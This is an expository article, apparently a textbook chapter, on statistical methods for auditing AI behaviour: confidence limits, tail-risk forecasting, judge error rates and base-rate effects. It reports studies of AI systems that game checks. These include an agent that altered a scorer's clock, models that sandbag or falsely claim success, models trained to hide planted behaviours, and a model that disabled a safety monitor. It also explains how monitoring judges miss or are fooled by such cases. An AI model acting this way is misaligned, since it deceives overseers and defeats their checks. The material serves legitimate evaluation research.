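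The wider interval also has a weakness. Miller's calculations assume that the questions are a random sample from a larger, unseen population. The auditor in the invented audit wrote the scenarios, perhaps because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and it is hard to say what population they represent. The interval accounts for chance variation in a random sample but not for the auditor's choice of scenarios.

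NIST also recommends generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that estimate how much results vary between questions and how much they vary when a language model answers the same question again. In one example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of problems, one about reading simple tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. Despite the similar averages, the language models were more consistent on any given question about tables, but their results varied more from question to question. These statistical models require more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

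The same split tells an auditor how to spend a limited budget. Following Miller, the variance of the estimated rate (the square of its standard error) is

variance = (V_between + V_within / K) / n

where n is the number of scenarios, K is the number of runs of each, V_between is the variance of the true rate across scenarios, and V_within is the average variance between runs of one scenario. In the clustered audit, V_between is about 0.0049 and V_within about 0.0055. Ten runs have already cut the second part to a tenth of its size, so running every scenario a million more times would reduce the standard error by only about 5%. Spending the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different scenarios of the same kind would have more than halved it.

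Repeated runs are still useful. With one run each, the four bad scenarios would have produced about two false claims, and the auditor could not have known whether the model makes false claims half the time in those scenarios or had made a rare error.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, to avoid this variation, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. A model that gives a false answer 30% of the time at its usual temperature may never give it at the lowest temperature, where it always takes the most likely option.

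Auditors can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same scenarios and averaging the difference in their scores on each one. If the models tend to fail on the same scenarios, much of the variation between scenarios cancels out. For two models with equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error of the difference is 29% smaller than if the auditor had treated the two audits as independent.

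### What a finding of zero allows

Now suppose that an audit of 2,000 independent runs had found no false claims. If the true rate per run is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^2,000. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible, set this chance to 5%. For any number of runs n,

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

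p ≈ 3/n

If an audit finds no false claims in n runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 2,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.15%, or 1,500 false claims in a million runs. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million clean runs.

The limit is higher if the runs are not independent. If the ten runs of each scenario merely repeat one another, the auditor has 200 pieces of evidence instead of 2,000, and the limit rises to about 1.5%. The right figure for scenarios like these will usually lie between this and the limit for independent runs, but the auditor can't tell where if none of the runs shows the behaviour.

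The rule of three also assumes that the audit would have detected a single case. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they checked about 700,000 items of GPT-5.4's traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They found none, and the rule of three would put the limit at about 4 in a million. They set it at 29 in a million because they assumed that their search would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. The evidence that the search would detect a behaviour appearing that often is thin. It rests mainly on one fairly common behaviour, the calculator trick, which the method would have caught in an earlier model.

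### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Limits like these are not reassuring for many deployments, which are so large that a failure an audit will almost certainly miss may still occur many times.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast such cases from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the bad output. A query that the model refuses today might produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts, and that probability is informative even if nobody has seen the bad output. For some behaviours, they calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words. For others, they estimate it by sampling the same query many times.

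They then convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They fit this line and extend it to queries rarer than any they tested.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose, with made-up figures, that in a test of 1,000 queries the riskiest 1 in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase.

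| Riskiest query in | Chance of the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries per substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for this kind of misuse when they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. The average error across all settings was still large, at a factor of about 50, but it was smaller with larger test sets. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, and it underestimated the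 risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

The researchers also forecast what share of queries would routinely trigger the behaviour, in cases where the test set contained no such query. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven. In a separate experiment on power-seeking and resisting shutdown, which used multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the typical error was a factor of about eleven. Forecasts this rough can still distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 100 million, which may be all a developer needs to decide whether to delay a release.

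The invented audit could not have used this method. With ten runs per scenario, the lowest nonzero rate an auditor can observe is 10%, and 196 scenarios would have scored zero. When Jones and colleagues relied on repeated sampling, they took 100 outputs per query, or 500 where too few queries had produced the behaviour.

The forecasts also assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. But attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes, and they made no forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test.

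Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail even when it extrapolates much less far. They took real user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest chance, across these messages, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

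They trace the error to three sources. Chance variation in the top few scores tends to make the forecast too high, which is consistent with the tendency of Jones and colleagues' method to overestimate. If the true scores curve away from the straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. And if real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, the line describes only the ordinary inputs and the forecast is too low. Fitting the line more carefully cannot fix this last problem, because the test data contain no information about the missing inputs.

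Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures fall on the line used for the forecast. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a password-guarding game and about 14 in a simulated maze with traps. The method may help a developer, but an outside auditor usually cannot retrain the model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more encouraging forecasts. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to predict the worst risks among the rest. But the set consisted of 309 requests with 25 paraphrases of each, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request on both sides. The test therefore provides little evidence about new kinds of requests. Here too, the number of independent units is closer to 309 than to 7,725.

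Importance sampling instead makes the rare behaviour happen more often, then corrects the estimate accordingly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies it to a model's outputs by sampling from an altered version of the model that is more likely to fail. The paper weights each failure by the original model's probability of writing that output divided by the altered version's probability. If the original would write an output once in a million attempts and the altered version once in a hundred, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples estimates the original model's failure rate.

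Importance sampling can turn a deliberate search into a proper rate because the researcher knows exactly how much the search favoured each case. An auditor who keeps rewording a conversation until the model misbehaves doesn't know this. Importance sampling can still give a poor estimate. If the altered model never produces some of the original's failures, the estimate omits them, and if it makes some failures vastly more likely and others only slightly, a few samples can dominate the result. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

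The correction also needs a precise description of what counts as ordinary. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts make a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources, in ten open-weight models and two leading commercial ones. This requires a reference distribution that gives every possible prompt a probability. The resulting rate applies to prompts drawn from that distribution, so a company whose customers write different prompts would need to define its own distribution.

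## Testing the audit on cases where the answer is known

In the invented audit, human reviewers confirm 21 of the judge's 60 flags and find that the other 39 were mistakes. The auditor still doesn't know how many false claims of success the judge missed in the 1,940 transcripts it didn't flag. One way to find out is to test the judge on known cases, which are transcripts that someone has checked for false claims without using the judge.

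### Sensitivity and the false-positive rate

A test on known cases produces two numbers:

sensitivity = real instances that the judge flags / all real instances

false-positive rate = clean transcripts that the judge flags / all clean transcripts

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a judge by these two ratios, estimated from a small hand-labelled set. In the invented audit, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The precision of these figures depends on the number of known cases. If the judge flagged 45 of 50 false reports and 10 of 500 honest ones, the Wilson interval would run from 79% to 96% for the sensitivity and from 1.1% to 3.6% for the false-positive rate.

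A judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate need to be read together, because a judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. *StepShield* (2026) compares several ways of detecting AI agents that have gone rogue. One screen caught 86% of the rogue transcripts but also flagged 78% of the clean ones. Flagging 78% of all transcripts at random would have caught about 78% of the rogue ones. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue transcripts and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones.

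The people who decide what the right answers are can also get them wrong. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested language models on solutions to maths problems that people had already marked as correct, so any reported error counted as a false alarm. They reread 50 of the false alarms. The model was wrong in 41, had applied a defensible but stricter standard in 8, and had probably found a mistake in the official label in 1. An auditor should expect more room for argument over a category such as deception than over maths solutions.

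### Moving the threshold

When a judge gives scores, lowering the threshold for a flag catches more real instances but also flags more clean transcripts. Here are made-up results for a judge that scores transcripts from 0 to 10:

| Flag scores of at least | Real instances flagged | Clean transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60% | 1% |
| 7 | 80% | 5% |
| 5 | 90% | 20% |
| 3 | 97% | 50% |

Plotting the second column against the third gives the judge's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen real instance higher than a randomly chosen clean transcript, with ties counting as half. A judge that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every real instance above every clean transcript has an AUROC of 1. The judge in the table has an AUROC of about 0.93.

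*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 language models as judges on 3,010 samples that paired misbehaviour with harmless conduct. It found a consistent trade-off between missing the misbehaviour and raising false alarms.

AUROC is useful for comparing judges because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. But an auditor has to pick a threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee a good one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.936 whose threshold was meant to catch 80% of attacks but caught 68% on the test data.

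In the same study, the false-positive rate depended heavily on which clean cases the tester used. Another detector flagged 12% of ordinary clean transcripts, 22% of transcripts in which an attack had failed, and 39% of clean transcripts chosen because they were hard to classify. An auditor who tests a judge only on plainly honest reports will probably underestimate how often it wrongly flags an honest model. If the judge is meant to detect false claims of success, the clean cases should include accurate reports that sound suspicious, such as a cheerful summary of a job that went well after several failures.

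A judge's effective threshold can also move without anyone changing it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave three open-weight models a maths solution to check. In some runs, the model's context already contained an exchange in which it had checked and repaired a different solution. With that exchange in context, one of the models, Ministral-3-14B, wrongly flagged 62.6% of correct solutions, down from 69.1% without it, and caught 95.7% of incorrect ones, down from 96.9%.

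Signal detection theory provides a way to tell whether a judge has become better or merely more lenient:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is 1.96. A higher d′ means that the judge separates real instances from clean cases better, and a higher c means that it is more reluctant to flag. For Ministral, d′ barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40, while c rose from −1.18 to −1.02, so the model became more lenient. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found the same pattern in all three models and with all five wordings of the instruction. They could not rule out a small gain in discrimination, which their design was worse at detecting.

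Leniency helped in this case because the models had been flagging so many correct solutions, but it could be harmful with a different judge. An auditor should therefore test the judge with the same instructions and context that it will have in the audit.

### METR's labelled transcripts

In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a collection of known cases called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR had started using language models to look for cheating in its own evaluations, but had no good way to check whether they were finding it.

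Some of the misbehaviour in MALT is natural, meaning nobody asked for it. METR found these transcripts by looking into unusually high or low scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using a language model to help sort transcripts. These transcripts include 103 cases of reward hacking and 32 in which a model gave up although it had plenty of resources left.

METR found almost no natural examples of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, so it generated 1,505 transcripts by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse certain kinds of work or otherwise hold back without being caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its written reasoning, which would have made the judge's job trivial, so METR had another model edit the reasoning so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

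People reviewed 2,690 transcripts, of which 1,676 showed a labelled behaviour and 1,014 were benign. METR presumed that the remaining 8,229 were benign but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong, which would be nearly 500 transcripts. If all of these contained the behaviour a judge was meant to detect, a perfect judge would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. METR avoided this problem by testing its judges only on the reviewed transcripts.

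Each judge read a transcript in pieces and scored it from 0 to 10. The best judges reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, which METR summarised as 80% to 90%. The 87% figure comes from only about 100 cases of reward hacking, so it is compatible with a true sensitivity of anywhere from 79% to 92%.

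Judges need to see a model's reasoning to detect some kinds of sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer may look like an honest mistake. Hiding the reasoning made the judges noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging, but it made little difference for reward hacking, which leaves traces in the code.

The judges also missed some flagrant cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, changed the clock that the scoring script used, so that the program appeared to run 1,000 times faster than it did. A comment in the code mentioned shrinking "the notion of time seen by the scorer". The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. An average sensitivity doesn't show how flagrant the missed cases are, so METR's results don't guarantee that a judge will miss only subtle ones.

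About 15% of the transcripts in MALT have a label for some behaviour, but METR warns that this figure is not an estimate of how often models misbehave. METR produced most of those transcripts by telling a model to misbehave, and found many of the others by looking where misbehaviour seemed likely.

### Newer judges on the same transcripts

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran METR's tests with newer judges, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best judge caught nearly all the reward hacking but only about 80% of the sandbagging.

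So judges improved a good deal that year at recognising reward hacking, but hardly at all at recognising sandbagging. METR's explanation for its earlier results may apply here too, since even a better judge cannot find evidence that isn't in the transcript. The newest models also cannot always be used as judges. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to classify the transcripts under METR's original instructions, which Hall and Thompson had kept so that the results would be comparable.

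Their interest in the question came from METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, some millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). It spent roughly $400,000 on language models to read them. It warned that these models might have made errors it hadn't caught, and that one of them often uncritically took the side of the agent it was reviewing.

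Hall and Thompson conclude that such judges are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not feasible where catching nearly every instance is very important. As they tried to catch more of the real cases, they had to sift through more false alarms.

There is a statistical reason why estimating prevalence is easier. If p is the true share of transcripts with the behaviour, then

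share flagged = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, adjusts the total for both kinds of mistake without identifying which verdicts were wrong. In the invented audit, it gives (3% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or about 1.14%, which is 23 of the 2,000 transcripts. This fits the human review well, because reviewers confirmed 21 false claims and a judge that catches 90% of them should have missed about two more. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that review agents handling customers' transactions, argues that anyone who has measured a judge's miss rate should use it to correct the reported quality, not just print it alongside.

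When the behaviour is about as rare as the judge's mistakes, a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can change the corrected result greatly. If the rate in the invented audit were 1% instead of 2%, the corrected estimate from the same 60 flags would be 45 false claims. If it were 3%, the estimate would be zero. A test on 500 honest reports cannot distinguish between these rates, as its interval of 1.1% to 3.6% shows. Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore most convincing for fairly common behaviour. For something as rare as the false claims in the invented audit, having people check the flags gives a much more reliable estimate.

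### When error rates do not carry over

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often in the audit as it did on the known cases, which may not be true. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that decided whether agents had completed tasks on the web. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the real successes in the shortest third of the transcripts, but between 18% and 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long transcripts probably differ in other ways, but a judge with these error rates will be much less accurate for an agent that tends to produce long transcripts.

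The size of the resulting error follows from the formula for p. Write s and f for the sensitivity and false-positive rate on the known cases, and s* and f* for the rates on the transcripts in the audit. The corrected estimate will then be off by

[p(s* − s) + (1 − p)(f* − f)] / (s − f)

When p is small, the second term dominates. Suppose the false-positive rate in the invented audit rises from 2% on the known cases to 2.5% on the new transcripts. If the true rate is about 1%, the estimate will be too high by more than half a percentage point, which is over half the true rate. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would lower the estimate by only about a tenth of a point.

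In the web-agent data, Ameur and colleagues used the judges' error rates on some agents to correct the success rate of another. The corrected rates ranged from 18.6 percentage points too low to 9.7 too high. They also simulated a comparison of four agents 250 times, and this kind of correction never ranked all four correctly, even with the judge's exact average error rates. They recommend having people label a random sample of each agent's own transcripts, which kept the largest bias in the simulation below 0.3 percentage points.

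### Reading the transcripts that the judge did not flag

If people review only the transcripts that an audit flags, they can correct false alarms but cannot find the cases the audit missed. Transluce's study of coding sessions also had this gap.

Reviewing only the flagged transcripts can also make a worse judge look better. Suppose the auditor in the invented audit raised the judge's threshold until it flagged only 15 transcripts, and reviewers confirmed 12 of them. The share of correct flags would rise from 21 of 60 to 12 of 15. But the judge would now miss at least 9 of the 21 false claims it caught before, and reviewers couldn't tell this from the 15 transcripts they read.

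The remedy is to read some of the unflagged transcripts as well. Suppose reviewers take a random 400 of the 1,940 and find no false claims. By the rule of three, the rate of false claims among unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 3/400, or 0.75%. Over all 1,940, that is about 15 misses. (This limit is slightly cautious because it ignores the fact that reviewers have already read a fifth of the pile.) The judge caught 21, so its sensitivity could be as low as

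21 / (21 + 15) ≈ 58%

That check alone therefore shows only that sensitivity is above roughly 58%, even though the reviewers read nearly seven times as many transcripts as the judge flagged. The result is compatible with the 90% measured on known cases but doesn't confirm it. If the judge missed only two or three false claims, a random fifth of the 1,940 transcripts would probably contain none of them. To rule out three or more misses, reviewers would have to read about 1,200 of the transcripts and find no false claims.

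Auditors use known cases because they can collect 50 false reports and count how many the judge catches, instead of looking for two or three among almost 2,000. The resulting estimate can be precise, but it comes from transcripts that differ from the audit's own. The random check avoids this problem because it uses transcripts from the audit itself, but it includes too few false reports to give a precise estimate.

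Ameur and colleagues describe a way to combine the judge's verdicts with human review. Start with a prediction m, based on the judge's verdict, of how likely a transcript is to contain the behaviour. Select transcripts for review at random, each with a known probability φ. Then estimate the overall rate as

average of [m + (R/φ)(Y − m)]

where R is 1 if a person reviewed the transcript and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the reviewer found the behaviour and 0 if not. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, because the randomly chosen reviews correct them. In the invented audit, reviewers read every flagged transcript, so φ is 1 for those, and about a fifth of the others. Each missed false claim that they found would therefore count as almost five.

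The auditor can sample unflagged transcripts at different rates, as long as the selection is random and every transcript has some chance of being chosen. Ameur and colleagues show that the most efficient plan is to review more of the transcripts whose status is most uncertain. In their simulations, however, a plain random sample had a variance only about 8% higher than the ideal.

Other search methods can also reveal what a judge missed, as when METR found a few obvious cases of reward hacking that its judges had passed over. A search guided by odd scores cannot measure the judge's sensitivity, because the cases it finds are not a random sample, but it can expose a weakness worth fixing.

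### Models with planted behaviours

Even if a judge reliably recognises misbehaviour in transcripts, an audit of a whole model can miss a behaviour that none of its scenarios draws out. To test for this, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an auditor can find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations in which an assistant showed it and others on documents describing a model that did.

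Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked. Those trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. To imitate a model that conceals its faults, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models further not to confess. One method used examples of replies that revealed nothing, and a stronger one also penalised confessions. After the stronger training, the rates fell to about 2% for the models trained on documents and 1% for those trained on conversations.

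The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right. With ordinary conversation as its only tool, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another model to write many text openings, had the target model continue them outside the usual chat format, and gave the agent all the results.

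The agent's success depended heavily on how often the behaviour appeared. It reliably found flattery, which shows up in ordinary replies. It rarely found the behaviour in a model that gave uncritical praise only to researchers from Anthropic, because the agent had no reason to claim to be one of them. A different tool helped by making the target model write messages as if it were the user. The model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed this hint and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

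The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. An auditor who tested a method only on the easiest group would greatly overestimate how well it works. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has acquired an unwanted behaviour by accident, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on as many kinds of model as possible.

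These success rates resemble sensitivities, but AuditBench doesn't measure a matching false-positive rate. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, the agent is told that there is one to find, and nine of its ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. False leads were still a problem. One tool altered the target model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the altered models often reported faults they did not have. Agents with this tool spent time following up these false reports, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

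### Training an auditor

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The first two rewards they used went wrong, showing what can happen when an auditor has an incentive to find something.

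One reward was a score, based on Petri's, for how concerning the target model's behaviour looked. The auditor learned to pressure the targets, which were ordinary production models, into confessions that earned the reward whether or not there was a real problem. For the other reward, Rosu and Wang hid a behaviour in the target's system message and rewarded the auditor only if it named that behaviour. This auditor became aggressive and manipulative. Between them, the two auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings and to announce conclusions they had not established.

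The same pressure can arise without training. A developer who tries several sets of instructions for an auditor model and keeps the set that produces the most alarming transcripts is selecting for the same thing as the first reward.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target model in the same scenario and reward the better one. This reward was harder to exploit. They also found that training had to include clean targets, which had no planted behaviour, or the auditor would report too many false positives. In the best version, clean targets made up half of the training. The resulting auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, where the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. It varied one detail of a scenario at a time and compared the replies, instead of pushing for a confession. It also did well on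 AuditBench's models, which it had not seen in training.

It is harder to confirm that a model has no faults than to confirm that a transcript contains no false claims. People can read a whole transcript and agree that nothing in it is false, but a model may have faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models kept whatever quirks the original Llama model had, so an agent could find a real problem and get no credit for it. A measured false-positive rate for whole models may therefore include some correct accusations.

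### Why known cases may be easier than real ones

A model told to misbehave tends to do so openly. METR says that its prompted examples are often obvious, and that a model might be able to hide its intentions much better in other circumstances. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested an automated audit on a model trained to sabotage. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, the model disabled the monitor's detection functions. In another transcript, its reasoning mentioned a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic". Anthropic says the main limitation of the work is its focus on overt sabotage.

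Planted behaviours may also be easier to find because of how researchers plant them. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its internal workings, while a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. This matters most for auditors who examine a model's internals, but the tool that had models continue raw text may also have benefited, since it worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents.

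Natural cases are an imperfect substitute because someone had to find them first. METR found its examples of reward hacking partly by looking for suspicious words and odd scores, so cases with neither are less likely to be in MALT. A judge that relies on the same clues will do better on MALT than on a random sample of reward hacking cases.

Known cases also tend to leave out behaviour that no single transcript reveals, such as the selective underperformance described earlier. Stein, Brown and colleagues note in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges reading one transcript at a time miss such failures, and METR expects real sandbagging to be among them. The labels in a collection like MALT apply to individual transcripts, so missing these failures cannot lower an audit's measured sensitivity.

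How hard a case is to judge depends on more than whether it is natural or prompted. In MALT, judges did better on natural reward hacking than on prompted sandbagging. But two tests on natural material suggest that good results on collections like MALT do not always predict good results elsewhere. *How good are slop-vestigators?* gave AI investigators the evidence from a real incident and compared their findings with a report written by people. The best model averaged 51.5% on a score that mostly measured how many of the report's findings it covered. GPT-6 Astra, one of the newer judges that Hall and Thompson tested on MALT, averaged 38.4%, partly because it was worse at choosing which findings to include.

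The other test concerns the same behaviour as the invented audit. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 transcripts of customer-service agents on a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. This check shows whether an agent that says "your refund has been processed" has processed it. Nobody had told the agents to lie. Advani searched the closing messages of failed runs for phrases that assert completion and found 616 false claims of success. People who checked a sample agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

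Five language models then judged a balanced sample of these transcripts under several sets of instructions. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false claims from real successes, even when Advani gave them the full task specification. The judges tended to accept the claims of agents that ended with a confident statement. A simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in a transcript reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Advani had trained it on labelled examples from the same benchmark, so it might do much worse elsewhere.

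The judges in that test were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may be harder to fool. Still, an auditor who reports a sensitivity of 90% for false claims of success should say whether the known cases included confident, well-written false reports like these. The auditor should also label those cases by checking whether the agent did the work, because a person who only reads the transcript may believe the agent too.

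## What a flag means when the behaviour is rare

In the invented audit, the judge flags 90% of false claims of success and only 2% of honest reports, yet human reviewers found that 39 of its 60 flags were mistakes. Most flags were wrong, even though the judge was as accurate as before, because honest reports outnumbered false ones by more than 80 to 1. At that ratio, 2% of the honest reports is a larger number than 90% of the false ones.

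### From error rates to precision

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a share p of transcripts contains the behaviour, and the judge has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f. Correct flags then make up s × p of all transcripts, and mistaken flags make up f × (1 − p), so

precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The table applies it to 10,000 transcripts and the judge in the invented audit.

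| Base rate | Real instances flagged | Clean transcripts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The judge has the same error rates in every row. In a test with equal numbers of false and honest reports, 98% of its flags would be right. That figure would overstate how often its flags are right in an audit where false reports are rare.

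The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a transcript contains the behaviour by s/f, which is 45 for this judge. At a base rate of 1%, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 45:99, a probability of about 31%, so it is strong evidence but still probably wrong. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate is above 1 in 46, or about 2.2%.

At a base rate of 1%, a judge that caught every false claim but still wrongly flagged 2% of honest reports would have a precision of 34%, only slightly higher than before. Halving the false-positive rate to 1% instead would raise the precision to 48%.

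Unflagged transcripts are much less of a problem, because at the same base rate about 0.1% of them contain a false claim.

### Medical tests and intrusion alarms

The problem is familiar from medicine and computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of ill people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is to overlook how rare the disease is and assume the chance is 99%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict unethical behaviour, credits the idea partly to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who wrote about it in 1973.

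Axelsson applied the arithmetic to software that raises an alarm when someone breaks into a computer network. A small network might produce a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from intruders. Even if the software caught all 20 and flagged only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one innocent record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits how useful such software can be. A security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all, and the same could happen to people who review a judge's flags.

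A balanced test set can make an AI screening tool's flags look more reliable than they would be where harmful messages are rare. In a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. For social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or access), the service caught 92.5% of harmful English messages and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. About half of the test messages were harmful, and 95.7% of the flags were right. If only 1% of messages were harmful, about 18% of flags would be right at the same error rates. Tuzhykov reports a more cautious figure of 8.3%, which allows for uncertainty in both error rates.

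In three other categories, the service wrongly flagged none of the harmless English messages, so its precision on the test set was 100%. But each category had fewer than 120 such messages, and finding no false positives in so few is compatible with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At a base rate of 1%, Tuzhykov's cautious estimate of precision is about 20%.

Precision also depends on how hard the clean transcripts are to classify. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised about 12 false alarms for every real attack when 2% of transcripts contained an attack. It flagged hard-to-classify clean transcripts about three times as often as ordinary clean ones. If it caught 80% of attacks at the same base rate, its precision would be about 12% among ordinary transcripts and 4% among hard ones.

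A balanced test can still show which of several judges is best. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for spotting false citations, points out that the ranking of tools by precision is the same at every base rate, because it depends only on the ratio s/f. The number of false alarms does change. If 2% of citations were false, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right, so a flag would about double the odds that a citation is false. Some models that caught at least 89% of the false citations would have a precision below 3%, because they also flagged so many genuine ones.

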